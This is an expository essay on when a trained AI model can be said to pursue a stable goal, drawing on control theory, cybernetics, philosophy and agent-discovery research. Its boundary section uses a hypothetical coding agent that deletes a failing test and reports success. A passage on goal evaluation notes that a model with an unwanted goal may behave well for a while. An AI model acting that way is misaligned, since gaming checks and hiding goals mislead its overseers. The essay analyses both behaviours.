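# When a trained model can be said to pursue a stable goal

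## Feedback, training and the question of goals

People who work with artificial intelligence often describe trained models as having goals. They say that a chess program "wants" to win, or that a coding assistant "is trying" to make the tests pass. Describing a model this way also means predicting how it will behave in new situations, and that prediction depends on the model having a goal that carries over to them. If the coding assistant's goal really is working software, one can expect it to look for another route when the usual one fails, even in projects unlike any its developers tried. There is no basis for that expectation if the assistant has only habits that produce working software in familiar cases.

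The simplest machines that people say "aim" at something are regulators such as thermostats and autopilots, which engineers study in control theory.

### The thermostat

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with the example of a household furnace. It is 50°F outside, and the thermostat is set to 55°F overnight. At six in the morning the setting rises to 65°F. Because the room is now colder than the setting, the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace heats the house faster than heat escapes through the walls and roof. The furnace shuts off when the room is slightly above 65°F and lights again once it cools to slightly below 65°F.

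The vocabulary of feedback fits onto this case piece by piece. The *system* is the bounded thing under discussion, here the thermostat together with the furnace. Its *output* is the quantity through which it acts on its surroundings, the heat. The *feedback signal* is a measurement of the results of that output, which returns to the system and affects what it puts out next; here it is the temperature reading. The system compares the reading with a *target*, 65°F, and the difference between them is the *error*, so that a reading of 58°F gives an error of minus 7. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the temperature off course, such as wind or an open door. Room temperature is the *controlled variable*, the quantity that the system holds near the target against disturbances. (The textbook draws the boundary wider, counts the house as part of the system, and so calls room temperature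 the output.)

A thermostat's reading is only a proxy for the temperature people care about. If the thermostat is in a living room next to a fire, someone in the study will be cold even when the error at the thermostat is zero.

Suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so that the furnace burns when the room is too warm and shuts off when it is too cold. Every part still works and the temperature reading still feeds back to the furnace, but the temperature now moves further from 65°F in whichever direction it first strayed. The *sign of feedback* has changed from negative, where the response shrinks the error, to positive, where the response enlarges it.

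Strength matters as well as direction, and the same textbook shows how with a simplified cruise control. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph to the car's speed, and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5 mph. A controller that ignores the speedometer and fixes the throttle at 6.5 degrees gets 65 mph on a level road and 60 mph on a 1% hill. A controller that reads the speedometer can instead open the throttle by 10 degrees for every mph of shortfall. With *r* for the target speed, *y* for the actual speed and *w* for the grade in per cent,

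y = 10 × 10(r − y) − 5w, which gives y = (100r − 5w) / 101.

The 1% hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph. The *loop gain*, which is how strongly the system responds to a given error, measured once around the loop, is 10 × 10 = 100. Even on a level road, the car stays about 0.64 mph below the set speed, because this controller presses the pedal only when there is an error. More gain would reduce this shortfall, but real systems take time to respond, and too much gain can make them unstable, as when a public-address system squeals.

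A controller that does not use its speedometer reading runs *open loop*. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, an online companion to a control textbook, calls systems *closed loop* when they influence one another in a cycle, and open loop when something breaks that cycle.

### How training works

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training finds them, and Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, lays out the basic procedure, gradient descent. First comes a *loss*, a single number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the right answers in the training data. Then comes the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The *update* moves each weight a small step the other way:

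new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

and the cycle starts over. Hanada's picture is a ball on a hillside in the dark. One lets it roll a little, stops it, lets it roll a little more, and ends up at the bottom of some valley, though perhaps not the deepest one.

The simplest example of training is a network that multiplies its input by a single weight. If the input is 1 and the weight starts at 1, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is half the squared difference between the answer and the output, the loss is ½ × (3 − 1)² = 2 and the gradient is −2. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the weight from 1 to 1.2, and the loss drops to 1.62. Training a large network works the same way, but with vastly more weights and usually with a small random sample of the data at each step.

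This procedure doesn't measure how the network gets its answers right. Hanada imagines a network learning to tell cats from dogs from pictures that include several huskies in snow. Such data can create a valley in the loss that corresponds to the rule "snow means dog", and a network in that valley scores well on those pictures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train language models, the programs behind chat assistants, in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Later stages often include *reinforcement learning*, in which a *reward* scores the model's outputs and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.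 The Safety Report calls rewards "positive feedback" and penalties "negative feedback" in the everyday sense of praise and blame, which is unrelated to the sign of feedback in a thermostat.

The *training loop* is the process that measures a model's loss or reward and changes its weights accordingly. The *training objective* is the loss or reward that developers built the loop to improve.

### How a model becomes an agent

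After training, a model's weights do not change when someone uses it. When a chat model answers a question, it adds each word it generates to the text from which it predicts the next, but it receives no new information from outside until the user replies.

An *agent* is a model with tools and a program that connects the two. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model then produces either a final answer to the user or a *tool call*, such as a command to print the README. If it produces a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, though the main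 output may be the files it has changed along the way. The user can then reply, for example to ask for a change to the diagram, which starts another round.

Codex sends the conversation so far with every query so that each request is self-contained. When the conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Because the weights are fixed, whatever keeps such an agent on course through a long task must be in the weights, in this running record, or in the agent's surroundings, for example in half-finished files.

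In the *deployment loop*, a model with fixed weights acts, observes the result and acts again. The feedback signal consists of tool results and the user's replies, and the loop changes the text the model receives and the world around it, whereas the training loop uses a loss or reward to change the model's weights. In practice the two loops overlap. Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning run the deployment loop many times inside the training loop, score each run and then update the weights. Many also continue fine-tuning a model after release, so the weights are fixed only between updates.

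### Three claims that people run together

"The model pursues X" may mean that its developers trained it toward X, that it behaves as if it pursued X, or that something inside it represents X and steers its actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew these distinctions in the form most later work uses. In a toy example from the paper that helps to keep them apart, an agent learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red.

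This agent's developers trained it toward doors, which one can confirm by reading the code for the reward. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what training selected an agent to do from anything the agent itself pursues. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but the cap pursues nothing. Hubinger and colleagues add that once training has ended, the agent's actions depend only on the weights that the reward helped to select, and no longer on the reward itself. It remains open whether the training objective has also become the *learned goal*, meaning what the trained model itself pursues, if anything.

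Observation can show what goal the agent acts as if it has. Hubinger and colleagues call this the "behavioral objective", the objective that a perfect method for inferring goals from actions would recover. In the training mazes, "reach doors" and "reach red things" fit the agent's behavior equally well. Only a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors can distinguish them. Another difficulty is that a behavioral objective can be attributed to almost anything, even a brick, which behaves as if its goal were to do exactly what bricks do.

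The claim about what happens inside the model is the most demanding. For Hubinger and colleagues, it holds when the model searches through possible outputs or plans and ranks them by a criterion represented within the model itself. Checking this requires examining the model's internal computations. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) attempts this with language models that write code. It looks for an internal encoding of the next sub-goal, such as merging the two halves in a sorting program, that is separate from the particular words the model is about to write. It reports components, which it calls goal heads, that carry such information. The claim also requires separate evidence that the model uses this information to choose its output.

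A model can be trained towards a goal, behave as if it pursued that goal, or represent it internally, and any of these can hold without the others. An agent that was trained to reach doors but walks past blue ones to red boxes does not behave as if it pursued doors. An agent could also reach the door in every familiar maze by following a memorised list of turns, without representing doors internally. Conversely, a model may contain a goal that its behaviour does not show. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives two reasons: a model may consistently fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a model with an unwanted goal may behave well for a while because good behaviour serves that goal. The study therefore pairs behavioural tests with probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal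 activity.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a goal needs an inner representation. Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals if attributing them to it is a good way to predict what it does. Jerry Fodor held that goals are inner representations that cause behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that examining a system's internals could ever settle the matter, because the environment partly defines a goal, so a mouse can be directed toward cheese without having the whole of that goal in its head. That seems right, but it is a much stronger objection to demanding a complete inner picture of X than to looking for some inner state that affects where the mouse runs.

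Observers can learn more about goals from behaviour if they change the circumstances. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a standard method from animal psychology. After a rat has learned to run to water at a particular spot in a maze, the experimenter moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, psychologists count this as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, they attribute the running to habit.

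### Five conditions

A claim about training, taken alone, does not justify saying that the trained model has a goal. These conditions bear on the stronger claims, about behaviour and about what lies inside:

1. There is a named system, with a stated boundary, and a named output through which it acts.
2. The system receives a measured signal of the results of its output and compares it with a target.
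3. The sign and the gain of the feedback are such that the error shrinks.
4. Describing the system by its goal explains or predicts more than a simpler description does.
5. The goal persists under stated changes in input, context, time or weights.

The first three conditions come from control theory, which Norbert Wiener and two colleagues turned into a theory of purpose in 1943. The other two come from philosophy and recent AI research. One possible reason to add them is that the thermostat easily meets the first three, even though describing it as "a switch that closes below 65°F" predicts its behavior about as well as describing what it wants.

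## Why feedback was taken as the mark of a goal

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. The device had to work out from tracking data where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces a short 1943 essay by Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth back to this work. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

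Teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, had a poor reputation among scientists at the time. It seemed to require causes that come after their effects, as if a cat's future catch caused it to chase the mouse. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to keep the concept of purpose without backward causation. A torpedo that homes on a ship responds at every moment to signals that have already reached it. If that is all its purpose consists of, purpose is compatible with ordinary physics.

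### The argument of 1943

The argument divides behaviour into narrower and narrower classes. It starts with a system (the paper's word is "object") whose insides the observer ignores. The system's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, its input is any outside event that changes it, and its behaviour is any change it undergoes with respect to its surroundings. These definitions apply to both a cat and a torpedo because they leave out what the system is made of.

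Behaviour is *active* if the system itself supplies the energy for it, and *passive* otherwise. A thrown stone is passive, since its energy comes from the throw. So is a soaring bird, which steers using energy that stays in the moving air.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the system reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defend the idea by pointing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract or in what order. They also deny that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final position. A gun can fire at random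 as easily as at a target. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because seeking the target is part of how it works.

Rosenblueth and colleagues next divide purposeful behaviour by whether negative feedback controls it. They call it *teleological* when it does, meaning that the system acts on its current error relative to a goal. Teleology in this sense does not involve future causes, and its opposite is non-teleology rather than determinism.

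"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because a system needs signals from the goal "at some time" if it is to reach the goal. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own classification, which includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. One of its examples is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for visual feedback to correct the movement. One can say that the snake received its signal earlier, when it saw the frog, but aiming once is not a feedback loop. Another example is a machine set to hit a lamp although it is insensitive to light, so it never receives a signal from the lamp. The premise supports a weaker claim, that somebody or something must have information about where the goal is.

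The paper further divides teleological behaviour by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes what the paper calls second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

Feedback can also defeat the purpose it serves. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots when the light turns. The overshoot produces a stronger correction, which produces a larger overshoot the other way, and the machine ends up missing the light. They noticed a very similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They tentatively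 suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Whether or not they were right about the cerebellum, the suggestion shows that they hoped their definition would turn talk about purposes into questions about signals, delays and damping.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the paper's definitions were far too broad. He pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) that they count a perfectly still object as "behaving" whenever the things around it move. He also noted that "correlation" ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, if a car runs out of petrol beside an oak tree, the oak would count as its goal, because the car has reached a definite spatial relation to it.

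The feedback clause partly answers this. The oak did not influence the car's route, and the car would have stopped in the same place if someone had moved the oak. But an observer has to pick a goal before measuring the error, and in less obvious cases several goals would explain the same movements.

Taylor's other main objection, which is harder to meet, is that people often look for things that are not there. Someone who feels through an empty drawer for matches is looking for matches, although no signal can come from matches that do not exist. Similarly, Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a salmon may swim home to a stream that has dried up. On the 1943 definition, the controlling signals come from the goal, so the salmon's journey would have either no goal or a different one. Okasha thinks this problem undermines any attempt to define goal-directedness by feedback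 alone.

A homing missile fired into an empty sky is in the same position as the salmon because it has nothing to home on. A thermostat's target is stored in its own setting, so the furnace lights even when no air in the house is at 65°F. A feedback account can therefore cover absent goals if the target is something inside the system. But the observer must then look inside the system, which the 1943 method was designed to avoid.

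Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, where they still defended observable behaviour as the test of purpose. One passage, quoted in the book *The Things We Do*, compares two cars that each follow a man, one with a human driver and the other with mechanical controls. If an observer would call the first car's behaviour purposeful, it is hard to see what in the second car's behaviour would justify not calling it purposeful too. A designer's intentions also do not settle what a weapon pursues. In another example from the reply, cited by Tugby (2024) in *The property of goal-directedness*, a weapon might be organised so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

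Neither example helps with the empty drawer. The reply also criticized Taylor for giving no account of purpose himself. He accepted the criticism and proposed that purposeful behaviour comes from an agent's desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. This account explains the drawer case, since a person can want matches that are not there. It also implies that a torpedo has a purpose only figuratively, unless we are willing to attribute beliefs to it.

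### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth and settles at the bottom. Hardly anyone would call this the pursuit of a goal. The 1943 classification also excludes it, because the marble's energy comes from whatever lifted it up the side. That makes its behaviour passive, and only active behaviour can count as purposeful. A pendulum coming to rest is excluded for the same reason. But by this rule a vulture that soars towards a carcass without beating its wings is also passive, and it would be strange to conclude that the vulture has no goal.

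Later defenders of the cybernetic approach relied on patterns of behaviour instead. The main ones were Gerd Sommerhoff, in a book of 1950, and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, in work from 1961 onwards. Sommerhoff wanted a single account to cover people, organisms without intentions, and machines. Two properties do most of the work in this tradition, and Tugby defines them roughly as follows:

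- *Plasticity*: the system reaches a given outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes.
- *Persistence*: when a disturbance within some range would otherwise prevent the outcome, the system makes changes that compensate for it.

Nagel's standard example is the water in human blood. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes it as a system with two main parts, kidneys that take water out of the blood and muscles that release water into it. When drinking or sweating moves the water content away from about 90 per cent, the kidneys and muscles change how fast they work to bring it back. A homing missile also passes both tests, because it can reach an aircraft from many launch points and it turns when the aircraft turns.

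The marble in the bowl also has both properties. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it comes back if someone flicks it away. A pendulum disturbed by gusts of wind behaves the same way. Nagel recognized that if these two properties were enough, almost every process that settles into equilibrium would have a goal, and the concept would no longer distinguish goal-directed processes from others.

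Bedau adds that, on this account, a malfunctioning system would have the wrong goal. A regulator that malfunctioned and now reliably held a room at 80°F would count as directed to 80°F. He treats this as a reason to reject the account. It is less obviously a defect if the question is what a trained model pursues, because that concerns the model's actual goal rather than the intended one.

### Can independent variables exclude the marble?

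To avoid counting the marble as goal-directed, Nagel borrowed a requirement called orthogonality from Sommerhoff. The variables that govern the system's behaviour must be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one variable is compatible with any values of the others at the same moment.

The pendulum shows how this is supposed to work. If the bob has mass *m* and hangs at an angle *θ* from the vertical, the force pulling it back along its arc is

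F = −mg sin θ

where *g* is the strength of gravity. For a given bob in a given place, the angle fixes the force. There is no way for the bob to hang at 10 degrees while gravity pulls it back as hard as it would at 20. The slope under the marble fixes the force on the marble in the same way. In a heated house, the laws of physics allow a room at 58°F with the furnace either on or off, and it takes wiring to tie the two together. So the thermostat seems to meet the requirement, while the marble and pendulum fail it.

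Bedau argues that requiring independent variables fails to separate pendulums from systems such as the blood, whose water content is regulated. If any two independent variables affecting the behaviour will do, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length changes with temperature, which is independent of gravity. If the system must instead have two independent *restoring* forces, as the blood has in the kidneys and muscles, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when someone puts a magnet underneath. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well would also exclude the blood, since the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water content and not to each other.

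Perhaps, then, the restoring forces should be independent of the disturbing ones. This criterion is closest to the reasoning about the pendulum above, but a regulator that works well would fail it, because a regulator's job is to match its response to the disturbance.

Nagel answered by setting aside any balance the system itself brings about and asking whether the variables would be independent without it. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The link between them comes from how the machine is built, and no law of nature guarantees it.

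Bedau replies that the same holds for the marble. Shattering the bowl leaves nothing to balance the disturbing forces, so the balance depended on that system's structure too. This answers Nagel's wording well but overlooks a difference between the cases. Unhitching the governor removes only the link between the arms, which can still swing, and the engine, which can still run. Shattering the bowl destroys the part that pushed the marble back. The governor has a separable connection between registering the deviation and responding to it, which the bowl seems to lack. If that is the relevant difference, counting variables was unnecessary, and the marble does not qualify as goal-directed because no part of its system measures the deviation.

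Making the causal connection more complicated does not give a system a goal either. Bedau imagines hanging one pendulum from another, adding an electromagnet powered by a waterfall, and making the length of a rubber band depend on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting system still has no goal.

Bedau argues that a marble in a bowl has no goal because its behaviour does no good to anyone. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its movement would benefit the animal and so would be part of a goal-directed system. On this view, no description of a system's dynamics, however detailed, could settle whether the system has a goal. The view explains the marble well, but it is harder to apply to a missile that turns round and chases the aircraft that fired it, since that benefits nobody and still looks like pursuit. Bedau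 could answer that homing mechanisms usually benefit someone, but then whether this missile is pursuing a goal would depend on a fact about other missiles.

### When a disposition is blocked or removed

Persistence and plasticity are easiest to observe in systems that succeed, but many goal-directed systems fail, like the overshooting light-chaser or a falcon whose prey escapes. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when no mouse comes out. An account of goals has to explain why the cat is waiting for a mouse and not for a bird.

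The natural answer is that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, chasing it if necessary. Tugby shows that this answer faces a problem philosophers already know from studying dispositions, which are properties such as fragility or solubility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so philosophers tried to define such properties by what would happen under the right conditions. On this approach, a wire is live if and only if current would flow through a conductor that touched it.

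C. B. Martin's counterexample is a device he called an electro-fink, which cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. So the wire has the disposition even though the conditional statement is false. Tugby describes a similar case for the cat. The moment the mouse appears, the cat's owner holds out some salmon, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. The cat was waiting for a mouse even though it would not have caught one.

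David Lewis proposed a revised test for dispositions, which asks what would happen if the thing kept, for long enough, the inner property that gives it the disposition. For the cat, this means asking what it would do if its state of mind did not change. The revised test handles cases where something removes the disposition, but not cases where something blocks it. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation without altering the uranium. Similarly, a hawk may keep its goal of killing prey in a place where it would never make a kill because strange shadows always disorient it.

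There are errors in the other direction too. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if a man who hated the noise stood by, ready to tear it apart. A hawk that reliably misses by a little, and so wounds its prey, behaves as if wounding were the goal. Scheffler's cat would have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, but that does not mean it was crouching there for cream.

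A purely behavioural definition of a goal has counterexamples, and adding "unless something interferes" does not fix it. Nobody could list every possible interference. If interference means whatever prevents the outcome, the definition is true of any outcome, and so is empty, because every outcome occurs unless something prevents it. If interference means whatever frustrates the *goal*, the definition is circular.

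Tugby does not claim to have proved that no such definition can work. He suggests treating goal-directedness as a real disposition, or power, of a system, which is directed to an outcome whether or not the outcome ever occurs. What the system would do in various circumstances is then a symptom of the power, not what the power consists of. This allows for failure, though Tugby grants that impossible goals may still be a problem. He also notes that such powers come in degrees, and that with a low enough threshold nearly all powers would count as goal-directed, including the marble's.

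The proposal also does not help an observer tell a hawk that means to kill from one that means to wound. Tests of behaviour remain useful for making that distinction, even if they do not define the goal. An experimenter who lists in advance the disturbances a system must withstand, and claims nothing about others, does not need a general clause about interference. This is a good reason to say that a goal persists under *stated* changes.

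Because of similar difficulties, Okasha thinks it better to stop defining goals by behaviour and to ask instead whether the system has an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. For example, a system might compare such a state with its actual condition and act on the difference. Tugby doubts that simple systems literally represent anything. If apparently goal-directed systems share no such inner feature, Okasha suspects that they are alike mainly in how human observers react to them. A tadpole becoming a frog, a salamander regrowing a leg and a salmon finding its stream all reach an end reliably, but understanding how one of them does it does not explain how the others do.

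### What feedback can and cannot establish

All these examples have few parts, which makes their feedback easy to find. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the leading cyberneticians, warned in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that the concept of feedback is clear in such simple cases but becomes artificial and of little use in more complex ones. Two parts that affect each other form one loop, and anyone who knows how it behaves knows a good deal about the whole system. If each part affects all the others, four parts form 20 loops (six through two parts, eight through three and six through all four), and ten parts form more than a million. Even knowing the properties of all 20 loops in the four-part system would not give complete information about it.

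Ashby's point is a problem for anyone trying to discover a system's goal by looking for its feedback loop. In a densely connected system, some loops shrink a deviation while others enlarge it, and each part belongs to many loops. We therefore learn little about what the whole system does from finding one negative feedback loop. An experimenter can still disturb one chosen quantity and watch whether it returns, but that tests the system's overall behaviour and does not depend on tracing loops.

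Some pursuits do seem to require feedback. According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr held that feedback merely makes a goal-directed process more precise. The snake's strike supports Mayr to the extent that the snake can do without feedback for a fraction of a second. But if the frog hops away through long grass, the snake has to keep tracking it, because no aim taken at the start can allow for hops the snake could not foresee. Likewise, the cruise control that ignored its speedometer could not adjust for the hill.

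Negative feedback also occurs in systems that pursue no goal. When the Earth's surface warms, it radiates more heat towards space, which works against the warming. Climate scientists count this as a negative feedback, and it helps to keep the planet's temperature within bounds, but they do not infer that the Earth is trying to stay cool.

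## Which system has the goal, and what counts as its output

In the furnace example, the target was 65°F whether or not the house counted as part of the system. With a language model, where we draw the boundary can change which goal the system has, or whether it has one.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent tries a few repairs, but one test keeps failing, so it deletes the test and reports success. The programmer complains that "the model just wants the tests to pass". That complaint could be about at least six different systems.

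### Six candidates

The smallest system is the set of weights. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a separate step draws one token from the list. The same weights also produce sonnets and tax advice, so saying that they have the goal of passing tests means that they tend towards passing tests under many different prompts, including prompts that ask for something else.

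The weights and a prompt together make a more specific system, whose output is a particular run of tokens. If the programmer had written "find out why this test fails", the agent might have left the test alone. If so, the prompt supplied part of the goal, and there is little reason to expect the same goal under other instructions.

Chat models also present a character, usually a helpful assistant with a name. The character's output is what it says and does in the conversation. If we attribute the goal to the character, we predict its behavior from the sort of person who would act as it has. For example, someone who deletes a test to look successful may also exaggerate in a progress report.

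Only the whole agent, including the tools and the running record of the work, receives test results. Its output could be either the tool call or the call's effect, in this case the deletion of a file. If the file is locked, the agent makes the same call but the file isn't deleted. An observer who counts the call as the output sees a completed action, while one who counts the effect sees an error and can watch whether the agent looks for another way to delete the file.

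Developers also run several agents together. One may write code while another reviews it, and the pair's output is the change they make to the project. If the writer aims to pass tests and the reviewer aims to approve changes quickly, the two may regularly release untested software even though neither aims to. We would need more evidence to show that the pair has that goal, since a regular result can be a side effect.

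The largest system that could have the goal is the training process, including the developers who run it. Its output is a set of weights. The developers may have rewarded passing tests, but if they dislike the resulting model, they can change the reward and train again. This system may therefore have working software as its goal even when the model it produced does not.

### An experiment for finding agents

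In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to identify by experiment which parts of a situation are agents and what their goals are. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, if those actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

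The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. Kenton and colleagues then add a second node for each variable, its *mechanism*, which stands for the rule that links the variable to its causes. Changing an ordinary node affects only one occasion, but changing a mechanism affects every occasion, so an agent has a chance to notice the change and adapt.

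Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese at one end. The graph has three variables:

- *D* is the mouse's decision to go left or right.
- *X* is the square where the mouse ends up. Because of some ice, this matches the decision only with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips the opposite way.
- *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

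The arrows run from *D* to *X* to *U*. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that has learned this goes right. The mechanism of *D* is the mouse's decision rule, and the mechanisms of *X* and *U* are the numbers *p* and *q*.

An experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The mouse now has only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese by going right, and it switches to going left. The experimenter records this as an arrow from the mechanism of *U* to the mechanism of *D*. The mouse also switches if the experimenter restores *q* and changes *p* to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips. This adds an arrow from the mechanism of *X* to the mechanism of *D*.

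The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese. To find out which of them the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter can cut the link between position and cheese, for instance by letting a coin toss decide whether the mouse is fed. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. The arrow from the cheese survives this check because nothing in the graph is downstream of the cheese.

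A further check cuts the link between the mouse's decision and its position. If the mouse lands in a random square whatever it chooses, it no longer has a reason to adapt to where the cheese is. This confirms that it had been adapting because of its decision's effects. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks *terminal*. Their algorithm labels the variable at the head of a terminal arrow a decision and the one at the tail a utility, meaning what the decision is for. Here *D* is the decision, *U* is the utility and *X* is neither.

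This approach does not require knowing in advance who the agents are. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct graph under assumptions including that every agent chooses optimally after every change. Real mice and language models do not always do so, and a mouse that was slow to learn would look indifferent to cheese.

### When is the system allowed to adapt?

A thermostat fails the test because it can compensate for an open door but not for a change in what its own action does. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering a heater so that it cools the room when switched on. An existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. If the thermostat's designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent.

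Kenton and colleagues also conclude that, in most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent by their definition but the policy it produces generally is not. Once training ends, the policy is fixed, so it will generally carry on as before even if its actions start to have different consequences. Training again in the changed environment would produce a different policy. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

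The phrase "would adapt" is awkward for anyone studying the trained model, because it may implicitly include retraining. Suppose developers penalise deleting tests, train again, and get a model that leaves tests alone. They have shown that the training loop responds to the consequences of deleting tests. They have not shown what the first model was pursuing, which depends on what it learned in training.

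A language model with fixed weights can also adapt in a way that a thermostat cannot. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) does not count thermostats as agents, for much the same reason as Kenton and colleagues, but notes that language models adjust their responses to the conversation so far without changing their parameters. Suppose a command that used to clear temporary files now deletes source code. A coding agent that sees this, restores the code and avoids the command from then on has adapted to a change in what its action does. An experimenter can therefore test the agent itself, rather than its training, within a single session by changing a consequence, letting the agent observe it and watching what the agent does next.

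One could object that the policy never changed. The weights may always have contained the rule "if a command deletes source code, stop using it", and the agent merely applied it. Whether the agent adapted then seems to depend on what an observer counts as adapting.

### Does every answer depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this difficulty is general. They start from four conditions that earlier writers had set for agency, and claim that nobody can judge any of them without first making a choice:

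- An agent needs a boundary. A person holding a stick may count as ending at the hand or at the tip of the stick, depending on what they are doing with it.
- An agent must be the source of its own action, like a bird flapping its wings and unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Formal tests for this depend on which variables the observer puts in the model.
- An agent must have a goal. But observers can attribute one even to a brick, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from idle ones.
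- An agent must adapt. A fixed policy looks adaptive if any change in output counts, since it responds differently to different inputs. It looks rigid if one notes that the same input always leads to the same action.

A *reference frame* is a set of these four choices. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they call the choices arbitrary. They argue for this philosophically and don't give a formal proof.

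The claim about the source of action draws on Kenton and colleagues, who give the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is correct or incorrect. If all three variables are in the graph, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and the correct reading its utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if the reading is left out. These results are consistent, because the designer chose the blueprint to get a certain thermometer and wanted that thermometer to get correct readings.

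An observer free to set all four standards could make them lenient enough to count the brick as having a goal, or strict enough to exclude nearly everything. The claim "the model has goal X" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says which system they mean and what standard they are judging it by.

Even if attributing a goal to a system depends on a frame of reference, some frames can be better than others. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it is a matter of fact once the frame is fixed, and a driver watching for speed limits has good reason to measure it relative to the road. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive power as one possible principle. If one frame leads to correct predictions about new situations and another does not, the choice between them is not arbitrary.

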